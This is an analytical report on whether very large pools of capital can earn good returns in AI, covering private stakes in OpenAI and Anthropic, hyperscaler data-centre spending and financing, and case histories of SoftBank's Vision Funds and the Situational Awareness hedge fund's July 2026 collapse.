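Defenders of very large funds reply that companies now stay private long enough to raise much more money and grow much more before they list. The records support this for the very largest companies. By June 2026 Anthropic had raised $124.3 billion and OpenAI $181.9 billion, according to PitchBook and NVCA. Together they had raised slightly more than the $300 billion in the example, but from dozens of investors over several years.

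Other companies have much less room for additional investment. The 13 other leading private companies that PitchBook and NVCA list, including the data company Databricks and the robotaxi company Waymo, had raised $86.7 billion in total. PitchBook and NVCA also count 945 US unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion) with a combined value of $5.3 trillion. Excluding OpenAI and Anthropic, the average unicorn is worth about $3.7 billion, so a 5% stake costs about $185 million. That is a useful investment for a large venture fund but about an eighth of the smallest useful position for a $300 billion pool.

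The ten largest unicorns after OpenAI and Anthropic would together be worth $843 billion if they listed at 40% above their latest valuations. A fund that bought at those latest valuations would get back 1.4 times its money. To triple its money, it would need to have bought when the ten were worth about $281 billion in total.

The largest companies also eventually leave the private market. Anthropic has listed, SpaceX bought xAI and then listed, and OpenAI has filed to list. PitchBook and NVCA expect fewer rounds this large in the near term, though they think other companies may start raising tens of billions. Once a company lists, anyone can buy its shares, so investors who can hold listed shares are able to invest more, but funds that must stay in private companies lose one of the few investments big enough to matter.

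### How much of the gain is cash

When Anthropic raised its $65 billion in May, its valuation before the new money was $520 billion higher than after the February round. Only $50 billion of new cash came in, so existing owners gained more than $10 on paper for each new dollar. PitchBook and NVCA warn that the headline valuation reflects the highest price in a round, and some investors may have paid less.

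Anthropic's listing gave those gains a market price, but most early investors couldn't immediately sell at that price. The venture firms Menlo and Lightspeed each held a stake worth about $25 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). At $88.30 a share, each stake equals about a quarter of the shares sold in the offering. If both firms tried to sell quickly, they would probably get much less than $50 billion in total.

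Share prices also often fall in the first year after listing. Of the ten largest US technology listings before SpaceX and the AI chipmaker Cerebras, only three were up after a year. Cerebras opened at more than twice its offer price and later fell below it.

Anthropic has also been unusually successful, which investors could not have known it would be when they chose it. The average return on all AI rounds of $1 billion or more since 2025 is still unknown, because most of the companies haven't gone public or been sold. Investors in OpenAI have only private valuations to go by, and the latest target was cut to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

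An investor also has to be able to hold a stake until its value rises. The bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX owned about 8% of Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Its administrators sold the stake in two parts in 2024, for about $1.3 billion in total. Even if new share issues had since cut that stake to 4%, it would have been worth about $50 billion on the day Anthropic listed.

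## Company accounts: returns on hundreds of billions spent on data centres

Few AI companies can take a billion dollars from one investor, but hundreds of billions a year are spent on data centres, including their chips and power equipment. Much of that money comes from four hyperscalers: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta (Facebook's owner) and Alphabet (Google's owner). Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their combined capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets, at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier.

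| Company | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Company's forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $128 billion | $78.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $91 billion | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $118 billion | $45.2 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $72 billion | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | About $410 billion | $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

The 2025 total is approximate because Microsoft's figure adds up four quarterly reports, as its financial year ends in June, and Meta's is the top of the forecast range that MarketBeat (2025) reported that October. Definitions also vary. Fitzgerald includes finance leases in Amazon's third-quarter figure, while *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) gives $75.9 billion for the same quarter. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's plan also covers robots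 and satellites, so some of the money has little to do with AI.

The companies have so far described only the direction of their spending for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend about $1 trillion together. Alphabet has already committed much of its share. It had $1.08 trillion of commitments at the end of September, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). These cover equipment, energy and leases that haven't started yet, and some run past 2031.

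### Spending has overtaken cash from operations

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon and Alphabet account for most of the decline.

| Company and period | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
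|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, year to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |
| Alphabet, year to September 2026 | $179.5 billion | $159.8 billion | $19.7 billion |
| Meta, January to September 2026 | $96.9 billion | $85.8 billion | $11.0 billion |

The Amazon row follows Amazon's own results, which deduct incentives and asset-sale proceeds from spending. Meta's operating cash flow comes from 杨's *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (2026). Microsoft's free cash flow was still positive in the third quarter, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), while the other three companies had negative free cash flow.

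Companies pay for data centres years before the centres finish earning, so a quarter of negative free cash flow doesn't prove that they are a bad investment. Other payments can also distort the figure. Alphabet's free cash flow in the third quarter was −$9.1 billion, but it would have been positive without changes in items such as unpaid bills, taxes and inventory, which used $17.4 billion of cash (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Alphabet still had to raise outside money, selling $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares during the quarter.

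Capital spending reduces profit more slowly than it reduces cash because companies spread an asset's cost over its expected life, as a yearly charge called depreciation. Alphabet's capital expenditure rose 114% from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, but its depreciation rose only 49%, to $8.4 billion. About 65% of its technical spending went on servers and networking equipment, which it usually writes off over six years. The rest went on data centres with lives of seven to 40 years.

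Suppose Alphabet spent $200 billion every year in those proportions and its buildings lasted 20 years on average. Depreciation on that spending alone would reach about $150 billion a year by the sixth year. Alphabet now records about $33 billion a year in depreciation on everything it owns, so today's profits reflect only a small part of the cost of the present boom.

### What a data centre has to earn

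A building can last for decades, but the chips inside may be worth little after five years. Suppose an investor spends $500 billion on assets that last five years and then have no value. To earn a return *r* over *n* years, the investor needs yearly receipts, after paying for power and staff, of

receipts = cost × *r*/(1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

To earn a 10% annual return on $500 billion over five years, an investor needs to receive about $132 billion a year. Of that, $100 billion recovers the original investment and the rest is the return.

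If the same capacity costs 20% more, the investor spends $600 billion and still receives $132 billion a year. The return drops to about 3%. A fairly small increase in price does this much damage because the assets have only five years to pay for it. The result is equally sensitive to how long they last:

| Useful life | Return if the assets cost $500 billion | Return if they cost $600 billion |
|---|---|---|
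| Four years | 2% | −5% |
| Five years | 10% | 3% |
| Six years | 15% | 8.5% |

The companies have disagreed about how long servers remain useful. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years. The rental market offers some evidence for longer lives. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in November 2025 that a customer had renewed a contract for Nvidia's H100 chips, first sold in 2022, at a price within 5% of the original. But this was a single contract, renewed while chips were scarce, and older chips may be too expensive to run once newer ones are plentiful.

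By the same rough arithmetic, if the four hyperscalers spend $730 billion in 2026 and divide it between servers and buildings as Alphabet does, they will need about $140 billion a year from it, before depreciation, to earn a 10% return. They would need $193 billion a year if everything they bought lasted only five years.

### When money can't buy capacity quickly

An AI data centre needs many parts, and a shortage of any one can hold up the rest. Manufacturers make the processor and its memory separately, then join them closely in a step called advanced packaging, which few factories can do at this level. The site also needs a grid connection, with transformers to lower the grid's voltage to one it can use, or gas turbines to generate its own power. Suppliers take years to build new factories, so when orders jump, they raise prices and customers wait longer.

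How much of an increase in spending becomes higher prices depends on how readily supply responds. Suppose that supply rises by about *ε* percent for each 1% rise in price. If total spending grows by a factor *g*, then

price grows by *g*^(1/(1 + *ε*)), and capacity by *g*^(*ε*/(1 + *ε*))

The four companies' spending is growing by about 78% in 2026. With that growth, prices rise 12% and capacity 59% if *ε* is 4, or 21% and 47% if *ε* is 2. The 21% rise is close to the 20% increase that cut the return to 3%. *ε* differs for each part and isn't known for data centres as a whole.

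Judging by measured prices, some inputs have almost certainly become much more expensive. TrendForce, a market research firm, forecast in January 2026 that contract prices for ordinary memory chips would rise 55% to 60% in one quarter. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that the company's capital expenditure included higher memory and storage costs (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*). The memory shortage also affected buyers outside AI by raising the price of personal computers.

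Buyers of power equipment have faced long waits as well as higher prices. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, estimated in 2025 that buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large power transformer and paid 77% more than in 2019. GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, expected to end 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts, or four years of output at the rate it planned for mid-2026.

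PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states, holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available at times of high demand. The price for most of the region rose from $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $270 the next year and $333 for 2027–28. The last price was the highest the rules allowed and more than ten times the 2024–25 price, but it did not bring enough new supply in time, and the auction fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of PJM's target.

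The higher price matters little to an AI investor, because for a one-gigawatt data centre it comes to about $120 million a year, while the site and its chips might cost $50 billion. Waiting for power costs far more. If the $500 billion of assets in the example sit idle for the first of their five years, the return falls from 10% to about 1.5%, which is worse than paying 20% too much for them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in November 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked sites with power.

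Delays also explain why companies sometimes spend less than they planned. CoreWeave cut its forecast for 2025 capital expenditure from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion after a data-centre developer fell behind schedule, according to Fortune (2025). *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though it had forecast more than $50 billion. Microsoft then lowered its forecast for the year by $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Alphabet warned in July that its profit margin would suffer because it was short of its own capacity and was renting more expensive cloud capacity from others, according to S&P Global.

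An investor with $300 billion, about two-fifths of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026, would add to this pressure. If *ε* is 2, building everything in one year would push prices up by another 12% and cut the return on a project that would have earned 10% to less than 6%. Spending $30 billion a year for ten years would raise prices by a little over 1% and reduce the return by about half a percentage point, but much of the money would have to be held elsewhere for years.

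Everyone else building data centres also pays the higher price, so in this market the effect of one investor's size is hard to separate from the effect of the total amount invested. Existing owners may gain from a shortage. If it lets them charge customers 20% more, even a builder who paid $600 billion earns 10% again. The risk is greatest for an investor who buys at shortage prices and rents out the capacity after the shortage ends.

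### Revenue is growing quickly too

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2026 that customers were taking new data-centre capacity almost as fast as the company could install it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had $578 billion of signed but unfulfilled orders, more than twice as much as a year earlier.

| Cloud business, third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth from a year earlier | Operating profit | Operating profit a year earlier |
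|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0 billion | 39% | $17.8 billion | $11.4 billion |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | $11.1 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | Not published | Not published |

The Google figures are from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google Cloud's growth had already reached 82% in the second quarter. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, credited this growth to demand for AI infrastructure and services. AWS and Google Cloud both have higher profit margins than a year ago. Those margins would probably have fallen if returns on data centres had already collapsed.

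This is good evidence of demand, but weaker evidence of high returns. The three businesses' combined revenue grew by about 56% in a year, while the four companies' capital expenditure grew by 84%. Margins are also unusually high at this stage, because the equipment is fully used and much of its depreciation is still to come. Some of the largest customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, pay partly with money they raised from the same cloud companies. That revenue is real, but it depends on investors continuing to fund the AI developers.

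Meta sells little computing to others, so it has to earn its return mainly through advertising. Its operating profit in the third quarter would have been $22.9 billion without a $9.9 billion legal charge, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Compared with the year-earlier figures from Meta (2026), this adjusted profit rose 11% while revenue rose 26%, so the adjusted margin fell from 40% to 35%. Meta expects its new AI model, Muse, to become profitable only after the model's running costs fall more than tenfold and its revenue grows.

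Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicts that AWS will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would raise its yearly revenue from $184 billion to more than $360 billion. Amazon also expects a strong return on the capital it invests. Jassy has a very large spending plan to defend, but he has also seen orders that outsiders haven't.

### Average returns and returns on the latest dollar

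Return on invested capital is a company's after-tax operating profit divided by the money invested in its business. Like a fund's average return, it averages over old and new investments, so it may not show how much the newest ones earn.

Suppose a cloud company has $200 billion of older data centres that earn 20%, or $40 billion a year. It spends another $100 billion on new ones that earn 8%. Profit rises to $48 billion and the average return falls to 16%. The new data centres earn less than a 10% target, but the company's average return still looks excellent.

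Suppose instead that the new data centres will also earn 20% once they are all open, but only 40% of them are open so far. They bring in $8 billion this year, so profit is again $48 billion and the average return is again 16%. The year's accounts are the same in both cases, even though the company should stop building in the first and continue in the second.

Alphabet's recent accounts are even harder to read. Its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, was about 16% of its total assets, down from about 21% a year earlier (using assets at the end of 2025). This fall doesn't measure what its data centres earn, because most of the growth in assets must have come from something else, such as cash and stakes in other companies. Total assets grew by $408 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while capital expenditure was only $132 billion.

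Returns can also be estimated by dividing the increase in cloud profit by recent capital expenditure. The table uses four times the rise in quarterly operating profit and compares it with spending in two different years, because nobody outside the companies knows how long the spending takes to produce profit.

| | Rise in yearly cloud profit | As a share of spending in the year to September 2025 | As a share of spending in the year to September 2026 |
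|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $26 billion | 22% | 12% |
| Alphabet | $30 billion | 39% | 19% |

Changing the assumed delay by one year halves the result. All four percentages are above or near what many investors would accept, which counts against the claim that the latest spending earns nothing. But they are not returns on invested capital. Including spending on equipment for shopping, search and advertising lowers the percentages for the cloud businesses, while including profit growth from older equipment and Google's sales of its own chips raises them. The percentages also don't show how long the profit will last.

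Part of the return appears outside the cloud businesses. According to S&P Global, Jassy said shoppers who used Amazon's AI assistant were 60% more likely to complete a purchase, and Alphabet's managers pointed to better search results and faster programming. The shopping figure probably overstates the benefit, because people who ask an assistant about a product may already be keener to buy it. But if AI does raise Amazon's retail sales, the profit appears in the retail accounts, while most of the equipment that produced it belongs to AWS.

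Net profit is an even worse guide because it includes changes in the value of shares the companies own, which don't measure returns on data centres. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on shares in the third quarter of 2026 after gaining $10.7 billion a year earlier. Amazon's profit in the third quarter of 2025 included a $9.5 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic.

The accounts show heavy demand and high average profits, but spending is growing faster than either cash flow or cloud revenue. That combination would be normal early in a profitable expansion, but it would also be normal shortly before returns fell, because companies order equipment in response to current shortages and receive it later.

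### How much lenders can take

Bank of America counted $121 billion of bonds issued by five large AI spenders in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years. Alphabet alone sold slightly more than $28 billion of bonds in the third quarter of 2026.

The strongest companies can borrow cheaply in their own names, but many projects use a separate company that owns one data centre and repays its lenders from the rent. Meta owns 20% of two such projects, in Louisiana and Texas, which Fitzgerald says will together cost $41 billion. Other investors and their lenders supply the remaining $33 billion (approximately), and Meta will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029.

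The Louisiana project sold about $27 billion of bonds in October 2025 at an interest rate of roughly 6.6%, or 2.25 percentage points more than US government bonds. Later that month Meta borrowed for 40 years in its own name at about 1.1 points more than the government. The 1.15-point difference adds about $310 million a year in interest on $27 billion. Lenders may have asked for the extra interest partly because the project's bonds are harder to trade and have a more complicated guarantee, not only because of the amount borrowed.

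Debt makes the owner's return more sensitive to the price of equipment. Suppose the owner of the data centres in the earlier example borrows half the cost at 6.6%. If the data centres earn 10%, the owner earns about 13% a year on the half it paid for itself. If the data centres cost 20% more and earn 3%, the owner earns roughly nothing, while the lender still collects 6.6%.

Lenders limit how much they will risk on one borrower. For three-quarters of its portfolio, a US mutual fund that calls itself diversified can generally put no more than 5% of its assets into any one issuer. For a $50 billion bond fund, that is $2.5 billion. International banking rules limit a bank's exposure to one borrower, or to a group of connected borrowers, to 25% of its core capital. A bank with $200 billion of core capital could lend one borrower up to $50 billion, though banks usually set much lower limits for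 themselves.

Separate project companies can hide some of this concentration. A fund may own bonds from several data centres and count each as a different issuer, even though the same tenant rents them all. If that tenant stopped paying, the bonds would all lose value.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the hyperscalers, mostly as debt. In January 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, put private credit funds' loans to AI-related companies at more than $200 billion, up from almost nothing. Both institutions were warning about dependence on debt, but their figures don't show that lenders have reached their limits.

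Market prices give slightly more direct evidence. In December 2025 the yearly cost of insuring against a default by Oracle, the software and cloud company, rose above 1.2% of the amount insured, the highest since 2009. A month earlier, the Financial Times reported that Deutsche Bank was considering ways to hedge its loans to data centres. A bank may buy such protection because it thinks default has become more likely, or because it wants to keep lending to the same borrowers while staying within its own limits.

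Demand for bonds from the most creditworthy borrowers was still strong at that time. Investors placed about $125 billion of orders for the $30 billion that Meta borrowed in its own name, although bond buyers often order more than they want. The limits seem to first affect the price and structure of loans to weaker borrowers and single projects.

Theory predicts that very large investors have bargaining power in big, urgent deals, and this may be true of data centre financing. The bond manager Pimco bought about $18 billion of the $27 billion bond issue for the Louisiana data centre, an amount few rivals could have bought at once. At 6.6% interest, Pimco's share earns about $1.2 billion a year, and would earn no more if the data centre did very well.

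## Case histories: SoftBank and Situational Awareness

SoftBank and the hedge fund Situational Awareness wanted a share of the profits from AI, unlike lenders such as Pimco. SoftBank has invested about $206 billion since 2017 through two Vision Funds and a smaller Latin American fund. Situational Awareness grew from $225 million to tens of billions of dollars in two years, then lost two-thirds of its value in July 2026. Both used borrowed money, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of debt.

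### A fund of nearly $100 billion

SoftBank launched the first Vision Fund in May 2017. Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund promised $45 billion and Mubadala $15 billion, and commitments eventually reached $98.6 billion. At the time, a $1 billion venture fund counted as large. The Vision Fund rarely invested less than $100 million in a company. By March 2020, according to SoftBank's results for that year, it had spent $75 billion on 88 companies, or about $850 million each.

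Few young companies had a good use for that much money. WeWork, which rented out shared offices, took $4.4 billion from SoftBank and its Vision Fund in 2017 and expanded rapidly. In January 2019 SoftBank invested another $2 billion at a valuation of $47 billion. When WeWork tried to go public later that year, other investors wouldn't pay close to that price. SoftBank rescued the company at a valuation of about $8 billion, but WeWork went bankrupt in 2023.

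SoftBank's size helped it get a better price for Uber shares. In January 2018 it led a group that bought shares from Uber's existing owners at a valuation of $48 billion, about 30% less than in the latest funding round. Few other buyers could have taken so many shares. But SoftBank sold the last of them in 2022 for only about 20% more than they had cost.

SoftBank's *Investor Briefing* (2026) gives both funds' results up to the end of June 2026, before fees, expenses and taxes:

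| | Vision Fund 1 | Vision Fund 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of investments | $87.8 billion | $110.7 billion |
| Total gain | $29.1 billion | $20.5 billion |
| Gain as a share of cost | 33% | 19% |
| Paid out to investors | $71.1 billion | $9.9 billion |

Investors in SoftBank's Vision Fund 1 have 1.28 times what they put in, counting both the money the fund has paid out and the value of what it still holds. Some of the money paid out came from loans rather than from selling investments.

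### Comparison with a technology index

The Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 large companies dominated by technology, is a reasonable benchmark for the first Vision Fund. An investor who put equal amounts into the index each month from May 2017 to December 2019 would have bought at an average level of about 7,000 points. By the end of June 2025 the index had more than tripled from that level, to about 22,700. According to Outlook Business' *How Swiggy Helped Lift SoftBank Vision Fund 2's Financials in Q1 FY26*, the first Vision Fund had gained $27 billion by the same date, which is about 31% of what it had spent.

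That comparison is too harsh, because the fund had returned much of its money well before 2025. But most of its payments to investors came after mid-2020, and the index has stayed above 10,000 since then. Even with badly timed sales, the same money in the index would have earned at least 43%, or about $38 billion, so the fund underperformed the index.

Size wasn't the only possible cause. The fund owned almost 5% of Nvidia and sold the whole stake in early 2019. If it had kept the shares, they would now be worth more than $240 billion, over twice the fund's original size. Nvidia was large and easy to trade, so lack of capacity didn't force that sale.

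The second fund's results also suggest that overpaying in a boom did more harm than the size of each investment. By mid-2022 the fund had bought stakes in roughly 270 companies for less than $200 million each on average, many of them near the 2021 peak in start-up prices, and it did worse than the first fund. But SoftBank's spending had helped to create the boom. Rivals raised much larger funds than before, partly to compete with it, including an $8 billion fund from Sequoia in 2018.

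### Betting on OpenAI

SoftBank's second fund recovered because of OpenAI. SoftBank reports that the fund gained $44.7 billion in the year to March 2026, which turned a cumulative loss into a cumulative gain of $21.8 billion. According to Quartz (2026), $42.1 billion of the year's gain came from OpenAI. Without that, the fund would have had a cumulative loss of about $20 billion.

By March 2026 SoftBank had invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI, and its stake was worth $79.6 billion. In February it had promised another $30 billion. 观点新媒体's *软银第二财季亏损1.12万亿日元 对OpenAI累计投资646亿美元* (2026) puts SoftBank's investment at $54.6 billion by the end of September and $64.6 billion in total. That gives SoftBank about 13% of the company, according to 凤凰网科技's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters.

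At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, a 13% stake is worth about $111 billion. OpenAI is now raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If that valuation excludes the new money, each dollar of SoftBank's first $34.6 billion would be worth about $3.40, and each dollar of the later $30 billion about $1.50. The later investment would still add roughly $14 billion of profit.

SoftBank's largest investment has therefore earned a much higher percentage return than the 88 companies it bought by March 2020. This is the best evidence in SoftBank's history against the simple claim that returns fall with size. But SoftBank hasn't sold the stake, and it was a lead investor in the March round that set the $852 billion valuation. Amazon, Nvidia and many other investors paid the same price, so the valuation is more credible than WeWork's was.

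### What it cost SoftBank to raise the money

SoftBank funded its OpenAI investment partly by selling other assets. In October 2025 it sold its remaining Nvidia shares, bought after its first Vision Fund exited Nvidia, for $5.83 billion and planned to invest some of the proceeds in OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025).

SoftBank also took on debt. From July to September 2026 it raised $56.5 billion, its highest quarterly total ever, including $11.9 billion of term loans and $10 billion of dollar bonds. It added $5 billion to a loan secured by shares in the chip designer Arm, bringing that loan to about $25 billion. Its financing costs for the quarter more than doubled to 462 billion yen (about $2.9 billion), or almost $12 billion a year at that rate, and OpenAI provides it no regular income to cover them.

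SoftBank lost $7.1 billion that quarter, compared with a profit of 2.5 trillion yen a year earlier (Kageyama, 2026, *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*). About $3.7 billion of the loss came from deposits on data-centre equipment in the United States that SoftBank no longer needed. Its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said competition for power equipment had pushed the company to order before settling the specifications. SoftBank may recover up to $2.1 billion through later purchases.

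The lost deposits are clearer evidence of a cost of scale than the total quarterly loss, much of which came from falling share prices. SoftBank was planning one of the largest data-centre sites in the world, while a smaller builder could have waited or bought standard equipment. But Goto's explanation also fits a shortage that hurt every builder, and a more patient company of the same size might have avoided the mistake.

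### The rise and fall of Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner published a long essay in June 2024 arguing that AI would advance much faster than most people expected. He then started a hedge fund to bet on that prediction. He invested in companies that supply AI developers with power, memory chips and data centres, and bet against software companies that he expected AI to replace. Valyu (2026), a research newsletter, puts the fund's seed money at $225 million.

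*On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Prajan, 2026) reports that Situational Awareness gained 67%, 33% and 56% in the last three quarters of 2025, then 439% in the first half of 2026. $100 invested in the fund on 1 January 2026 was worth $539 at the end of June.

AI shares then fell sharply in July. The Nasdaq-100 lost more than 10%, and the fund's main holdings lost between 27% and 54%, according to *Anatomy of a Margin Call* (2026) by SpotGamma, which sells options data to traders. The fall was concentrated in AI suppliers. The Dow and the S&P 500 both reached record highs in early August, according to Cassidy's *What Does the Humbling of Leopold Aschenbrenner Mean for the A.I. Bubble?* (2026).

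Banks that had lent to the fund issued margin calls, which require a borrower to add cash or sell assets when the assets securing a loan fall in value. The fund couldn't raise enough new money, and on 30 July it sold most of its listed shares to Citadel, a hedge fund firm that manages $71 billion. Herbst-Bayliss, Saini and Sen, writing for Reuters, put the fund's loss for the month at 67% and its portfolio of listed shares at $16 billion.

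The fund survived and, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026), was still up 88.5% after fees for the year to September. The figures are consistent, since $539 less 65% is about $189. They also imply that the fund gained about 6% in August and September.

The 88.5% gain applies only to money that was in the fund all year. Anyone who invested $100 on 1 July had $35 three months later. The trading firm Jane Street, one of the fund's backers, said its stake was flat for the year after the July loss (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). This may be because it added money after the year began. A fund can report a high percentage return but earn its clients little if most of their money arrives shortly before a large loss.

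### How large was the fund?

Published figures for the fund's size differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Figure | Date | What it probably measures |
|---|---|---|
| $5.5 billion | End of 2025 | US holdings disclosed to the regulator |
| Up to $24 billion | Mid-2026 | An estimate of the fund's size |
| $45 billion | Peak in July 2026 | Total assets, probably including borrowed money |
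| $16 billion | End of July 2026 | Listed shares just before the sale |
| About $10 billion | After the sale | What the fund had left, mostly private companies |
| $1.58 billion | End of September 2026 | US holdings disclosed to the regulator |

The first figure is from Goldman (2026), *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*. The $45 billion is from Son (2026), *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, and the last figure is from 晓静 (2026), *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*. The regulatory filings omit short positions, foreign shares and private companies, so they understate what the fund owned.

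Prajan puts the July loss at about $35 billion, which matches the fall from $45 billion to $10 billion. But if clients had owned all $45 billion, a 67% loss would have left them with about $15 billion. If the remaining $10 billion is what clients had left after a 67% loss, they had about $30 billion before the fall and lost about $20 billion. The other $15 billion would then have been borrowed money that the fund repaid.

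No filing shows the fund's full balance sheet, but the hypothetical one below fits most of the published figures:

| | Before the fall | Just before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed holdings | $35 billion | $16 billion | Nil |
| Private companies | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Debt | $15 billion | $15 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Clients' money | $30 billion | $11 billion | $9.4 billion |

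The last column assumes that Citadel paid 10% less than the market price, as reported in Hedgeweek's *Citadel’s crisis investing playbook back in focus after AI hedge fund rescue*. This gives a loss of 69%, close to the reported 67%. In reality, the fund had probably sold some shares and repaid some debt earlier in July.

### Concentration, borrowing and the forced sale

The same balance sheet roughly indicates what caused the loss. Its listed holdings fall by 54%. With the same mix of assets and no borrowing, the fund would have lost about 42% of its clients' money. An investor in the Nasdaq-100 lost a little over 10%.

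| Cause | Loss, in percentage points of clients' money |
|---|---|
| General fall in technology shares | 10 |
| Concentration in a few AI suppliers | 32 |
| Borrowing | 21 |
| Selling to Citadel at a discount | 5 |

On these figures, concentration did more damage than borrowing, although the banks couldn't have forced a sale without the borrowing. In March the five largest positions made up 76% of the fund's disclosed US holdings. The fund also held options that would pay out if chip companies' shares fell. SpotGamma argues that these gave little protection because the smaller companies in the fund fell two to four times as far as the chip companies, while its bets against software companies also lost money.

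Reports that the fund borrowed up to four times its clients' money, or held positions worth that much, need careful reading. If it had owned $4 of these shares for every $1 of clients' money, a 27% fall would have wiped it out. The four-to-one figure may include options and bets against shares, or refer to only part of the portfolio.

Borrowing does more harm to a large investor because its own forced sales can lower prices. Suppose lenders require the fund's own money to be at least 40% of the value of its listed holdings. If *A* is that value, *E* is the fund's own money in them and *m* is the required fraction, a fund that falls short must sell

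sale = *A* − *E*/*m*

If the $35 billion of listed holdings fall to $22 billion while the debt stays at $15 billion, *E* is $7 billion, or 32% of the holdings. The fund must sell $4.5 billion of shares and use the money to repay debt. A small fund in the same position could stop there, because its sales would not affect the price. If the large fund's sales push down the price of its remaining shares by 5%, it loses another $0.9 billion and must sell a further $1.3 billion. Other investors who expect these sales may sell first.

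### Position size against daily trading

The best evidence on the size of the fund's individual positions is its filing for the end of March, which shows how much of each company it owned. The table converts those stakes into days of trading. The middle column assumes that about 0.5% of a company's shares trade each day, which is Bouchaud's ratio. The last column assumes 4%, because popular AI shares often trade much more heavily.

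| Company | Share owned | Days of total trading at 0.5% a day | Days at 4% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific, data centres | 8.2% | 16 | 2.1 |
| IREN, data centres | 3.5% | 7 | 0.9 |
| Bloom Energy, power equipment | 2.3% | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| CoreWeave, AI cloud | 1.7% | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| SanDisk, memory | 0.8% | 1.6 | 0.2 |

A seller who stays within a tenth of daily volume needs ten times as long as one who sells the full daily volume. Selling the Core Scientific stake would have taken about 20 to 160 trading days, far too slow for a fund facing margin calls.

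The square-root law gives a rough cost for selling more quickly. With a daily volatility of 6% and the 0.7 used earlier for *Y*, selling the Core Scientific stake would have cost an average of 4% to 11% of its value. The same method gives 3% to 7% for IREN and 1% to 4% for SanDisk. A 10% discount on the whole portfolio is therefore more than it would usually cost to sell these positions one at a time. But the fund had to sell them together in a falling market, and the shares tended to fall at the same time. By July it had also trimmed its positions in Core Scientific and Bloom Energy and built a large stake in the cloud company Nebius.

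The same estimates suggest that the fund's own buying caused only a small part of the earlier gain. Building the Core Scientific position might have raised the share price by 6% to 17%, compared with a 439% return. Investors who copied the fund's disclosed holdings may have added to the gain, and some of them probably sold when the fund got into trouble.

### What Citadel gained

If the $16 billion was the shares' market value, a 10% discount cost the fund $1.6 billion, and missing the recovery cost it more. By mid-afternoon on the day of the sale, the shares SpotGamma tracked had risen 20% to 27%. On $16 billion of such shares, Citadel would have had a paper gain of about $5 billion to $6 billion, before any loss on the short positions it also took over. The Reuters reporters couldn't establish its actual profit. A Bloomberg headline listed in PULSE's *Situational Awareness Not Target of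 Predatory Shorts, S3 Says* (2026) reported a 6% gain for Citadel after the deal. That would be about $4.3 billion if it applied to all the money the firm manages.

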